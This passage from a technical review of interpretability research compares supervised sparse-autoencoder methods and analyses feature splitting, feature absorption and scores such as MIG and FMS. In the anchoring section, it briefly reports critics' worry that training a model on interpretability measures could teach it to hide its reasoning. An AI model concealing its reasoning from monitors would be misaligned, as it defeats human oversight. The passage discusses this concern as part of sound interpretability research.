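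They give each feature two scores, one for how well its best name fits the pictures that activate it and one for how reliably it steers a larger model's output towards that name. They keep the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and delete the other 35,536. Because the scores are added, a feature that is weak on one can still be kept if it is strong on the other.

A concept on the user's list gets a slot only if none of the remaining features has its name. On the VLG-CBM list, the concepts that need slots are the 1,284 that the full SAE left uncovered and any whose features were all deleted. This saves a lot of training, but it relies on CLIP-Dissect, which gives each feature the name that fits it best, even if the fit is poor. A listed concept can therefore go without a slot because a remaining feature has its name but matches it badly. Pruning by score should make this less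 common.

The slots have their own linear encoder *E*<sub>cb</sub> and decoder *D*<sub>cb</sub>, which work alongside the features that remain:

$$c = E_{\text{cb}}(v - b), \qquad \hat{v} = D_{\text{sae}}\,z + D_{\text{cb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(c) + b.$$

Here *v* is CLIP's activation vector, *b* is a constant offset, *z* holds the activations of the remaining features, and TopK keeps the five highest slots. A picture can have high values for any number of listed concepts, but at most five of them help rebuild the activations.

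Nobody labels the pictures by hand. A smaller version of CLIP scores every picture against every concept name, and these scores serve as labels. That makes it easy to change the list, though any mistakes that CLIP makes about a concept become part of the slot's training. Three objectives then use the pictures and the scores:

- For reconstruction, the researchers minimise the squared distance between *v* and its rebuilt version. This updates both the slots' encoder and their decoder, and makes up for some of what the deleted features contributed.
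- For interpretability, they match each slot's values over a batch of pictures to CLIP's scores for its concept. They cube both sets of numbers first, so the pictures with the strongest responses count the most. This updates only the encoder.
- For steerability, they pass the rebuilt vector through the slots' encoder a second time and match the result to the same CLIP scores. This updates only the decoder.

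The remaining features stay frozen throughout. The researchers alternate between the objectives, using a separate optimiser for each, so they don't have to choose weights for a combined loss.

The steerability objective lets the labels influence the decoder, which they cannot do in AlignSAE. A slot's direction must now also be one in which the encoder detects the concept. But the user wants to steer a different model. A direction that the encoder detects easily could still have little effect on a language model that receives CLIP's activations, so the objective makes the encoder and decoder consistent without directly training control over that model. When Kulkarni and colleagues added it, their steerability score rose by 2.9%, a modest gain that fits this interpretation.

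### Labels for where a concept is and what it does

A single number per concept leaves out much of what an image model represents, such as where in the picture a beard is. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each concept two labels. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, labels the concept as present or absent. A segmentation model outlines where it is, and the researchers blank the outline if the first model labels the concept absent.

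Training has three stages. First, an encoder learns to predict each concept's presence and outline from an image classifier's activations. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a decoder to rebuild the activations from those predictions. Finally, they freeze both and train 36 unlabelled units, called free tokens, to rebuild what the concepts leave out. The concepts are therefore used to rebuild the activations before the free tokens are, whereas AlignSAE trains slots and free features together.

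Ding and colleagues describe the two parts as orthogonal, but no loss term enforces this. The free tokens receive the complete activations and could still encode a concept such as a beard if that helped to rebuild the remainder. The outlines do seem to tie the concepts to their locations in the image. With only facial concepts on the list, the concept part's error in three early layers of the classifier ResNet-18 was about 1.4 times as high on the background as on the face. For an alternative trained only on whether each concept was present, the two errors were about equal.

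He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, work with diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it step by step. They train an ordinary SAE on the activations of the network that predicts the noise, then freeze it. For each concept, they learn a linear map from the SAE's code *z* to a change in the activations:

$$\Delta h = W z + b.$$

They add this change to the activations, and the model produces an edited picture. The loss is low if the change in the picture, measured with CLIP, matches a change in description, for instance from "a face" to "a smiling face", and if the rest of the picture has changed little. Training each map takes 1,000 real pictures. The features with the largest weights in *W* count as aligned with the concept.

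CASL therefore trains no new features and cannot supply one that the SAE lacks. It is also supervised on an effect, so the features it selects for smiling help to produce a smile but may not be the ones that are active on smiling faces. He et al. then steer with the selected features as a causal check of their meaning. Since training had already adjusted the map to produce the intended change, success mostly indicates that a few features are enough to produce it.

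### Writing the code from the labels

If the labels for every input are known, an SAE needs no encoder to work out which features should be active. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) use the labels to set in advance which entries in the code are zero. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, combining attributes such as hair colour, pose and setting. Each concept has a block of ten entries, which are all zero when the prompt lacks the concept and hold learned values when the prompt includes it. Training adjusts those values and the decoder to rebuild the numerical representation of each prompt, with no sparsity penalty.

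The ten values for a concept are the same in every prompt, which makes the method simpler than it looks. Multiplying them by their decoder columns and adding up the results always gives the same vector, *v<sub>k</sub>* for concept *k*. The rebuilt representation of a prompt with the concept set *S* is just

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in S} v_k.$$

One value per concept would allow exactly the same reconstructions. The method amounts to a linear regression of the representations on yes-or-no labels, and it cannot represent a concept as stronger in one prompt than in another.

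El Harzli and colleagues edit a picture by replacing one block with another, such as brown hair with blond. The hair colour changed in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, including in combinations missing from the training prompts. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes alter other parts of the picture. The method has no free features, so anything outside the list is lost or mixed into the concept vectors. It also cannot detect concepts in a new prompt. The researchers describe a version with an encoder, but it still needs the labels because it multiplies the encoder's output by a mask that marks which concepts are present.

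Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a similar sum as a benchmark for SAEs trained without labels. They chose a task that earlier researchers had analysed closely in the smallest GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

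Each value of each attribute gets a vector, which requires only averaging. For "Anna" as the name that appears once, it is

$$u_{\text{Anna}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{Anna}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

the mean activation over sentences with that value minus the mean over all sentences. The rebuilt activation is the overall mean plus one vector for each of the three attributes. If the activations hold no linear trace of an attribute, its vectors shrink towards zero as the data grow, so a badly chosen attribute contributes little.

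Averaging and regression can give different vectors when concepts occur together. Suppose "hat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "gun" adds (0, 1), and that two of four prompts contain both, one contains only a hat, and one contains neither. Regression recovers the two vectors exactly. Averaging gives (0.25, 0.17) for "hat", and the second number comes entirely from the guns. A template that varies its attributes independently avoids this problem, but ordinary text would not.

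Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes a crucial modelling decision. They took theirs from the earlier analysis, which had found that GPT-2 uses these three attributes to solve the task, and the alternatives they tried did no better. Their list was therefore based on evidence about the model, unlike a list of toxicity or privacy labels, which is based on what a user wants to detect. Even compared with this benchmark, some SAEs trained on the task's sentences without labels let the researchers edit attributes about as effectively.

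The earlier analysis also limited the method to a task that someone had already worked out how the model performs. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) replaced that analysis with an automated search for the parts of a model that process each attribute. They also fitted a weight for each vector, so that an attribute could be present to varying degrees. They applied the method to models up to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

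### Describing a frozen model or shaping one

All of these methods leave the original model's weights unchanged. GPT-2 would answer the biography questions the same way without Yang and colleagues' SAE. Labels can determine which part of a frozen model's activations is called "birth city", but they cannot add information that the model had not already computed. Other researchers use labels while training the model itself, which makes the position of a concept a property of the model, though one the researchers created.

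Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, demonstrated this in very small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and rebuild it. The network scales each compressed vector *z* to length 1. For examples labelled "red", the researchers add a loss that pulls the vector towards a direction *v* chosen in advance:

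$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - z \cdot v.$$

The loss is 0 if the two directions coincide, 0.5 if they are 60° apart and 1 at a right angle. A second term applies to all examples and keeps their vectors from bunching together by penalizing the cosine of the angle between each pair, raised to the 100th power. A cosine of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.37, while a cosine of 0.9 gives almost none, so the term pushes only near-duplicates apart. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to place red on the chosen axis, even though the researchers deliberately made the labels noisy.

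According to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, someone who searches a finished model for a concept cannot be sure of finding every feature that represents it, so reserving a place for the concept beforehand should make removal more reliable. In the colour networks, pulling red towards the axis still left other colours free to use it. Removing the red component from the activations raised the error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other test colours intact, but permanently zeroing the weights for that axis harmed cyan as much as red. The researchers then added terms that pushed all examples away from the axis early in training, before pulling red back. In the resulting network, zeroing the weights raised the error for red to 0.34, about what a random colour would give, and did no measurable harm to cyan.

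That network was the most selective among the best of 60 training runs, and selectivity varied considerably between runs. Colours are also an unusually easy case because their similarities and labels are unambiguous. Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tried the method on transformers, the type of network behind language models, where information might bypass the anchored layer. Critics worry that training a model on interpretability measures could teach it to hide its reasoning. The summary's reply is that anchoring affects only where a model represents a concept and gives it no reason to avoid representing it. This is plausible for red, but the colour networks are too simple to test it.

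Gradient routing localises concepts by restricting weight updates, rather than by acting on activations as anchoring does. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes masks that block some of the updates from chosen data, so that, for example, a set of documents changes only one region of the network.

A much larger example is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how it splits the hidden state *h*, the vector from which the model predicts words, into three parts:

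$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The first part is a weighted sum of vectors for labelled concepts, the second is a similar sum for unlabelled ones, and ε is the remainder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled concepts.

Any hidden state satisfies the equation, because ε is defined as whatever the two sums miss, so only training pushes the model to use the concepts. During training, the researchers randomly drop parts of ε so that the model cannot rely on it. They also sometimes replace the predicted concepts with the true labels, which limits how much extra information a concept's activation can carry. A further penalty discourages the unlabelled concepts from duplicating the labelled ones.

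Steerling's labels apply to whole passages, as Guided SAE's apply to whole texts, but its loss does not require every token in a labelled passage to express the concept. It combines the concept's activations on the tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. A single toxic word can therefore account for a passage's toxic label.

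The table compares the methods. "Other features" means whatever the SAE or model has besides the labelled concepts.

| Method | When labels enter | Source of labels | What the researchers train | Several concepts at once? | Other features | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSAE | Second phase of SAE training | Question templates | Whole SAE | No | Trained with a penalty for overlap with slots | No |
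| SCAR | During SAE training | Toxicity scores, annotators, paired texts | Whole SAE | One slot only | Trained on reconstruction | Weights no, but the SAE replaces a layer's output |
| Guided SAE | During SAE training, or afterwards | Existing text and word labels | Whole SAE | Yes | Trained on reconstruction | No, except when steering |
| Concept bottleneck SAE | After SAE training | CLIP | Encoder and decoder of the new slots | Yes, up to five in reconstruction | Weakest deleted, rest frozen | No, except when steering |
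| Concept-SAE | First of three stages | Vision-language and segmentation models | Concept part, then free tokens | Yes | Rebuild the remainder | No |
| CASL | After SAE training | CLIP and text descriptions | One linear map per concept | Separate map for each | Frozen | No, except when steering |
| Supervised decoder-only SAE | Before training, as a fixed pattern of zeros | The prompts themselves | Decoder and concept values | Yes | None | No |
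| Supervised dictionaries | When averaging activations | Sentence templates | Nothing beyond averages, or fitted weights in SAGE | Yes, one value per attribute | None | No |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | While the network learns | Noisy colour labels | Whole network | Yes | Arrange themselves around the anchor | Yes |
| Steerling-8B | While the model learns | Annotation pipeline | Whole language model | Yes | Unlabelled concepts and a remainder | Yes |

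## Feature splitting and absorption, and whether alignment reduces them

Yang and colleagues reserved a slot for each concept because an ordinary SAE may spread one concept over many features. Researchers have closely studied two causes of this fragmentation, feature splitting and feature absorption. Labels may not affect every cause in the same way.

### How a broad concept loses its feature

Ideally, an SAE has one feature that is active on all inputs containing a broad concept and on no others. In feature splitting, several narrower features cover those inputs together, each active on only some of them. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an SAE with one feature for commas and another for question marks, but none for punctuation marks in general.

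In absorption, the broad feature exists but is inactive on some subset *A* of *C*, where a narrower feature is active instead. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for female names that is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has a feature of its own. If both features were active on "Lily", the SAE would represent both the broad concept and the narrow one, so the narrow feature is not a fault in itself.

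Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. Someone who looks for a punctuation feature in an SAE that has split it will find only narrower features. With absorption, the inputs that most strongly activate the female-names feature are still female names, so its description looks right, and people will notice that it fails to activate on "Lily" only if they test that name.

A wider SAE might split a feature because the model itself makes finer distinctions, or merely because splitting lowers the loss. Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues isolated the second explanation. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from exactly two underlying features. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed features still had a lower loss than the best SAE with two features, for every sparsity weight up to about 7. In their GPT-2 task with two names, Makelov and colleagues also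 found that an SAE had split one binary attribute, which name comes first, across at least ten features. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no discernible common meaning.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Suppose "mathematics" has the direction (1, 0) in activation space and "algebra" has the direction (0, 1). Every algebra text is also a mathematics text, so its activation vector is (1, 1), while other mathematics texts have (1, 0). Two SAEs each have two features with directions of length 1. One SAE uses the true directions. The other keeps (1, 0) but points its second feature along their sum, which rescales to (0.71, 0.71).

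| Text | Activation vector | Code with true directions | Penalty | Code with combined direction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, not algebra | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Algebra | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct both vectors exactly. But on algebra texts, the combined direction needs only one active feature, at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty from 2 to √2 and leaves the "mathematics" feature inactive. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove the general version for any strengths of the two concepts. They also show that the TopK rule favors the combined direction even without a penalty term, because using one active feature instead of two frees a place in the code for another feature.

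The encoder can produce this pattern easily. If the first feature's encoder row is (1, −1), it gives 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1), so the feature now detects mathematics without algebra. Nor does training have to jump from one solution to the other. If the "mathematics" feature drops only to 1 − δ on algebra texts and the second feature makes up the difference, the penalty is

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

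which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0, through 1.62 at δ = 0.5, to 1.41 at δ = 1. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

This depends on the narrow concept never occurring without the broad one. If some texts had the vector (0, 1), the SAE with the combined direction could not reconstruct them exactly, because it would have to subtract "mathematics" and ReLU rules out negative activations. Its squared error on such a text would be at least 0.5. Absorption is therefore a particular risk for hierarchies, where the narrow concept implies the broad one by definition.

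Shi and colleagues point out that the two true directions here are orthogonal, so absorption can arise without superposition. It comes from the sparsity objective rather than a lack of room in the model. They also caution that the argument only compares solutions within one family and does not prove that the best possible SAE for a real model would absorb features.

### A missing "short"

The best evidence from a real model comes from Chanin and colleagues, who looked for features that track a word's first letter in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, as summarised by Shi and colleagues. One feature matched words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.81 against a linear probe. But it was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active.

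To check that the second feature had taken over representing the first letter, they removed its contribution at that word and measured how much higher the model scored the correct letter than the others. The gap fell by more than 6 logits, the units of a model's raw scores, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Removing the "short" feature no longer had this effect once they had taken the "starts with S" direction out of it.

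This is one feature in one SAE, but across many SAEs the average absorption rate reached about 0.35, and it rose in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues note that the rate depends on three thresholds set by hand, with no estimate of false positives, and that the test covers only first letters. The test also stops working from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

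### Counting the features active on a concept

Yang and colleagues did not measure splitting or absorption directly. They used two scores of how concentrated a concept is, whatever the cause. Let *A*<sub>c,k</sub> be the average activation of feature *k* on questions about concept *c*. Dividing by the total over all features gives each feature's share:

$$B_{c,k} = \frac{A_{c,k}}{\sum_{k'} A_{c,k'}}.$$

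The top-1 concentration is the largest share. The effective number of features is the exponential of the shares' entropy:

$$\text{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k}\log B_{c,k}\Big).$$

If one feature has the whole activation, the effective number is 1, and if *n* features share it equally, the number is *n*.

AlignSAE scored about 1 from the middle layers onwards. An ordinary SAE scored in the hundreds to thousands at every layer, and its top-1 concentration was close to 0. Yang and colleagues conclude that labels turn a diffuse set of features into a compact one.

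However, the two results do not seem to be computed over the same set of features. The paper defines the shares over the concept slots alone, of which AlignSAE has six for the biographies. The effective number for six features cannot exceed 6, so the ordinary SAE's higher figures must come from a sum over the whole code. If AlignSAE's figures follow the definition as written, they leave out the 10,000 free features, where any fragments would be.

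An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the birth city slot has 0.95 of the slots' activation on birth city questions, and the other five have 0.01 each. The effective number is 1.3. Now suppose 200 free features have as much activation as the six slots combined, spread evenly among them. Counting these features raises the effective number to about 32 and halves the top-1 concentration to 0.475, even though the slots' activations are the same.

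A count over the whole code has the opposite fault, because it includes features unrelated to the concept. Each biography question also names one of 1,000 people. Suppose an ordinary SAE had a perfect birth city feature and one feature per person, each with an activation of 1 when active. Every birth city question would activate two features, and the concept would not be fragmented. But averaged over all the questions, the birth city feature would have half of the total activation and each person's feature would have 0.0005 of it, which gives an effective number of 63. The ordinary SAE's effective numbers, in the hundreds or thousands, could therefore partly reflect the variety of the questions. Even a like-for-like comparison on this score would not establish how many features represent the concept.

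### The gap between the best two slots

Their other measure does ask whether a feature is informative about the concept. The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) finds the two slots, *j*<sub>1</sub> and *j*<sub>2</sub>, whose activations reveal the most about whether concept *k* is present, and compares them:

$$\text{MIG}_k = \frac{I(z_{j_1}; k) - I(z_{j_2}; k)}{H(k)}.$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H*(*k*) is the initial uncertainty about the concept. A score of 1 means that one slot fully determines the concept and no other slot gives any information about it.

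Yang and colleagues report a score of 0.173 for AlignSAE on the six facts, against 0.000 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. For the 20 relations of the two-step task, the scores are 0.035 and 0.004. They describe these as infinite and about ninefold improvements, but dividing by a score that rounds to zero gives an enormous ratio. The score is also a gap between two features, so it can be zero either because both identify the concept perfectly or because neither is related to it.

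AlignSAE's own MIG scores look low for slots that bind so well to their concepts. Suppose each question involves one of six equally common concepts, and each concept has a slot that is on only when that concept is present. The uncertainty about whether a given concept is present is 0.650 bits. The concept's slot removes all of it, while any other slot removes 0.048 bits, because a question about birth dates cannot also be about birth cities. The MIG is therefore (0.650 − 0.048) / 0.650 = 0.93. The same calculation for 20 concepts gives 0.99.

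| | Six facts | 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| AlignSAE | 0.173 | 0.035 |
| Perfect on-off slots | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Perfect on-off slots, divided by the uncertainty over all the concepts | 0.23 | 0.065 |

The last row allows for a different reading of *H*(*k*). If the researchers divided by the uncertainty about which of the six concepts a question concerns (2.58 bits), perfect slots would score only 0.23, and AlignSAE's 0.173 would be a respectable result. The score also depends on how mutual information was estimated, and the paper does not name its estimator. Slot activations are continuous, so mutual information has to be estimated from a limited sample, for instance by sorting the activations into bins, and coarse bins can hide much of the information a slot carries.

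The slots could also be less selective than the binding figures suggest, because binding requires only that the right slot be the most active on each question. Suppose the birth city slot has an activation of 2 on a birth city question, where its nearest rival is at 1, and 3 on a birth date question, where the birth date slot is at 4. The right slot is the most active both times, yet the birth city slot is more active on the birth date question than on its own. If this happened often, binding would be perfect and the MIG low. The published scores are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the other two.

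### Removing the best feature

Härle and colleagues' Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) searches the whole code, so it avoids the main problem with the effective number. They train a decision tree on texts labelled for a concept. The tree classifies each text through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature. The first test uses the most informative feature, and the accuracy of that test alone is acc<sub>0</sub>. They then compute two further quantities.

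The local score shows what happens without that feature. The researchers delete it, train a new tree and record the accuracy acc<sub>1</sub> of the next best feature:

$$\text{FMS}_{\text{local}} = 2\,(\text{acc}_0 - \text{acc}_1).$$

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the local score is 1 if the first feature is always right and every other feature is useless. The global score shows how much the first tree gains as it uses more features. It is 1 minus the average gain over acc<sub>0</sub>, so it is 1 if further features add nothing. The total combines all three:

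$$\text{FMS} = \text{acc}_0 \times \frac{\text{FMS}_{\text{local}} + \text{FMS}_{\text{global}}}{2}.$$

Härle and colleagues scored an ordinary SAE that EleutherAI had released for Llama 3 8B. Its best feature had an accuracy of 0.75. Without it, the next best reached 0.70, for a local score of 0.10. The global score was 0.79 because extra features raised accuracy by 0.21 on average. The total is 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2 = 0.33. They report 0.34 because they calculated a total for each of three datasets and then averaged the totals, while the figures used here are already averages.

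If no feature had any relation to the concept, the total would still be 0.25, so the scale does not start at zero in practice. The best accuracy would be 0.5 and the local score 0, but the global score would be 1 because adding useless features never helps.

The next table compares the Guided SAE with an SAE trained on the same texts without labels. The values in the column for the next best feature are derived from the local score. The privacy row shows the average over 24 concepts.

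| Concept | SAE | Best feature | Next best feature | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| | Guided | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| | Guided | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Private information | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
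| | Guided | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

On average, the labels raised the total from 0.27 to 0.52. The best feature for each concept was always the slot trained on that concept, so nobody has to search for it. The ordinary SAE's trees needed an average of 41 nodes, each testing one feature, to match the accuracy of that single slot. They needed more than 750 for IP addresses, usernames and telephone numbers.

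But the labels improved only the slot. With the slot deleted, the best remaining feature in the Guided SAE has an accuracy of 0.71 or 0.72, slightly above the best feature of the ordinary SAE. If the labels had concentrated a scattered concept in the slot, that accuracy should have fallen towards 0.5. Accuracies are also similar after the top five features are deleted, at 0.65 to 0.68 in the Guided SAE and 0.62 to 0.68 in the ordinary one. The Guided SAE appears to have gained a good detector for each concept without its other features becoming less informative about that concept.

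Härle and colleagues also trained the EleutherAI SAE further with labels, which allows a comparison of the same SAE before and after.

| Concept | Best feature, before → after | Next best, before → after | FMS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.37 → 0.46 |
| Private information | 0.64 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.24 → 0.33 |

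The paper's main text presents these figures as a comparison of Guided SAEs trained with labels early or late. But the appendix calls the first set an ordinary SAE, and the averages match the worked case above, so the figures compare SAEs trained without and with labels. The best feature again improved. The next best barely changed for toxicity and style, but it predicted private information much better than before. This may be because the 24 slots overlap, since related slots, such as those for given names and last names, were weakly active together.

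However, a high accuracy for the next best feature does not always indicate a fault. In the Guided SAE for toxicity, the second-best feature was active on swear words, and in the one for style, the third-best was active on words such as "shall". Both are reasonable concepts that happen to predict the labelled one, but they still lower the slot's local score. A perfect hierarchy would also lower it. If half the test texts are about mathematics and 40% of those are about algebra, a perfect "algebra" feature predicts "mathematics" with an accuracy of 0.7. The local score for a perfect "mathematics" feature could then be no higher than 0.6.

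Toxicity gained the least from labels. Härle and colleagues suggest that it is too complex for one feature and might do better if divided into concepts such as hate speech and profanity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that one ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary in activation space can. If insults and threats lie on opposite sides of harmless text, no single feature can be active on both and inactive on the text between them, however many labels it is trained on, so some splitting would be necessary.

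### Labels and absorption

None of these scores measures absorption itself. To test whether labels reduce it, researchers would need a hierarchy of concepts and would have to compare how often the broad feature is inactive on narrow cases before and after alignment. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Härle and colleagues ran that test on their labelled concepts.

In principle, labels could be very effective against absorption. Suppose each algebra text is labelled as both algebra and mathematics, and every slot has its own yes-or-no loss, as in the Guided SAE. If the "mathematics" slot falls from 0.95 to 0.05 on such a text, its cross-entropy rises from 0.05 to 3.0. In the example with the sparsity penalty, absorption reduced the penalty by at most 0.59λ, or 0.059 if λ is 0.1, so the label loss would easily outweigh that reduction. The version of AlignSAE's loss that leaves slots out of the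 sparsity penalty goes further by removing the incentive to switch them off.

Labels would have the opposite effect with AlignSAE's softmax, which allows only one correct concept per input. An algebra text labelled "algebra" therefore counts as evidence against "mathematics". Training would then lower the "mathematics" slot's activation on every algebra text, leaving the same gap that sparsity causes in an ordinary SAE. The six biographical facts exclude one another, so a perfect score on them is no evidence about absorption.

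The longer list of 91 Freebase relations does contain nested concepts. One relation covers the places a location contains, and another covers the countries in a continent, which is a special case of the first. The softmax treats the two as mutually exclusive. The continent relation may well bind weakly because it has only four subjects, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but the overlap could also explain it. A proper test could use labels like TaxoSAE's, which count a narrow concept as an instance of the broader one.

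Härle and colleagues measured absorption with and without labels when they ran SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, to check that labels had not damaged the SAE in other ways. With labels, the mean absorption fraction rose from 0.338 to 0.607 for the SAE trained on toxicity data and from 0.061 to 0.414 for the one trained on privacy data. It barely changed for the Shakespeare SAE (0.425 to 0.416).

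They mark higher values as better, but Jin and colleagues, who use the same benchmark, say that lower absorption scores are better, which fits the name of the measure. If so, adding labels made absorption much worse in two cases out of three. The other features may have become less reliable as the slots formed. The result doesn't necessarily mean that the toxicity slot misses some toxic texts, since the benchmark tests first letters and no label concerned spelling. With one SAE per condition, each trained on a narrow set of texts, the evidence is too weak to settle this, but it does not support the claim that labels leave the rest of the SAE unharmed.

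### Reducing both without labels

Several methods change the training objective instead, so that broad features survive even if nobody has listed them. The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls. Its features are ordered, and the first few must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). Each group has its own reconstruction error, and training minimises the sum.

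The mathematics example shows why this helps. Suppose "mathematics" is in the first group and "algebra" is not. An algebra text has the vector (1, 1). If the "mathematics" feature is active, the first group can rebuild (1, 0), leaving a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the first group rebuilds nothing and the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss, far more than it cuts from the sparsity penalty, because the first group has no "algebra" feature to rebuild the mathematics component instead.

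In Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues make the hierarchy explicit by assigning features to parents and allowing a feature to be active only if its parent is. A "Lily" feature whose parent was "female names" could never be active without it, so that pair could not show full absorption, though a feature elsewhere in the tree could still absorb the name. Each level must reconstruct the activations together with the levels above it, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically moves inactive features to parents that need more children. On GPT-2, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and both did better than a plain TopK SAE. The rigid structure also left many of Tree SAE's features dead.

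C2R, the method of Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty that compares activations across a batch of texts. For each feature *i*, it finds the feature *j* with the most similar direction and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big),$$

where ρ<sub>ij</sub> is the cosine of the angle between their directions (or zero if it is negative), and ‖*Z*<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of feature *i*'s squared activations over the batch. Take ten mathematics texts, two of them about algebra. The ordinary sparsity penalty is 12 with the true directions and 10.8 with the combined one, so it favours absorption. The sum in brackets is 4.58 with the true directions and 4.83 with the combined one, which reverses the preference.

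The weight in front, ρ², makes a bigger difference. The true directions are at right angles, so ρ² is 0 and the pair adds nothing to the loss. The combined direction is 45° from "mathematics", so ρ² is 0.5. In this example, C2R therefore works mostly by discouraging similar directions, which the earlier method OrtSAE also does.

Jin and colleagues compared these methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features per SAE and five training runs per method. The baseline was Batch TopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input. The reconstruction score compares the model's predictions from rebuilt activations with its original predictions, where 1 is the best score.

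| Method | Absorption rate | Features per first letter | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.963 |

All three remedies cut absorption by more than half. The Matryoshka SAE has a lower rate than C2R here and in every other comparison the paper makes between them except the one on Qwen3-8B, although the paper's text credits C2R with the best absorption result. On Qwen3-8B, even the untreated SAE had a rate of only 0.007, so absorption evidently varies a great deal between models. Jin and colleagues prefer C2R because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less faithfully, though the difference in this table is small. The ranges for C2R and OrtSAE overlap.

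The evidence on splitting is much weaker. The measure is the average number of features needed to detect each first letter, across all 26 letters. C2R's score of 1.04 is equivalent to one letter being split in two, and Batch TopK's 1.10 to two or three letters. On Qwen3-8B, all four methods had the same score. First letters may be a poor test of splitting, since there was so little to remove.

These methods do not replace a list of concepts. A Matryoshka SAE may protect the broad features in its first group, but nothing guarantees that "birth city" is among them, and Martin-Linares and Ling note that the same features may not reappear after retraining. Shi and colleagues add that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the model uses one.

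Two features that look like parent and child may be unrelated. The usual test requires only that the parent be active whenever the child is. Cao and colleagues examined a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". By this test, one of its children was a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was faintly active on those words for no apparent reason.

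Härle and colleagues propose exploring Matryoshka-style structure in their own method. In the combined method, labels would keep a listed concept's slot active on its narrow cases, and the nested reconstruction errors would do the same for broad concepts that nobody listed.

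## Interpretability as people and automatic scores judge it

A Guided SAE's slot detects its concept better than any single feature of an ordinary SAE. This doesn't show whether people find the slot easier to understand, partly because researchers use "interpretable" for at least four different results. A person can describe what the inputs that activate a feature have in common. A person can use that description to predict whether the feature will be active on a new input. The feature can score highly on an automatic measure. It can also match a name that someone chose before training.

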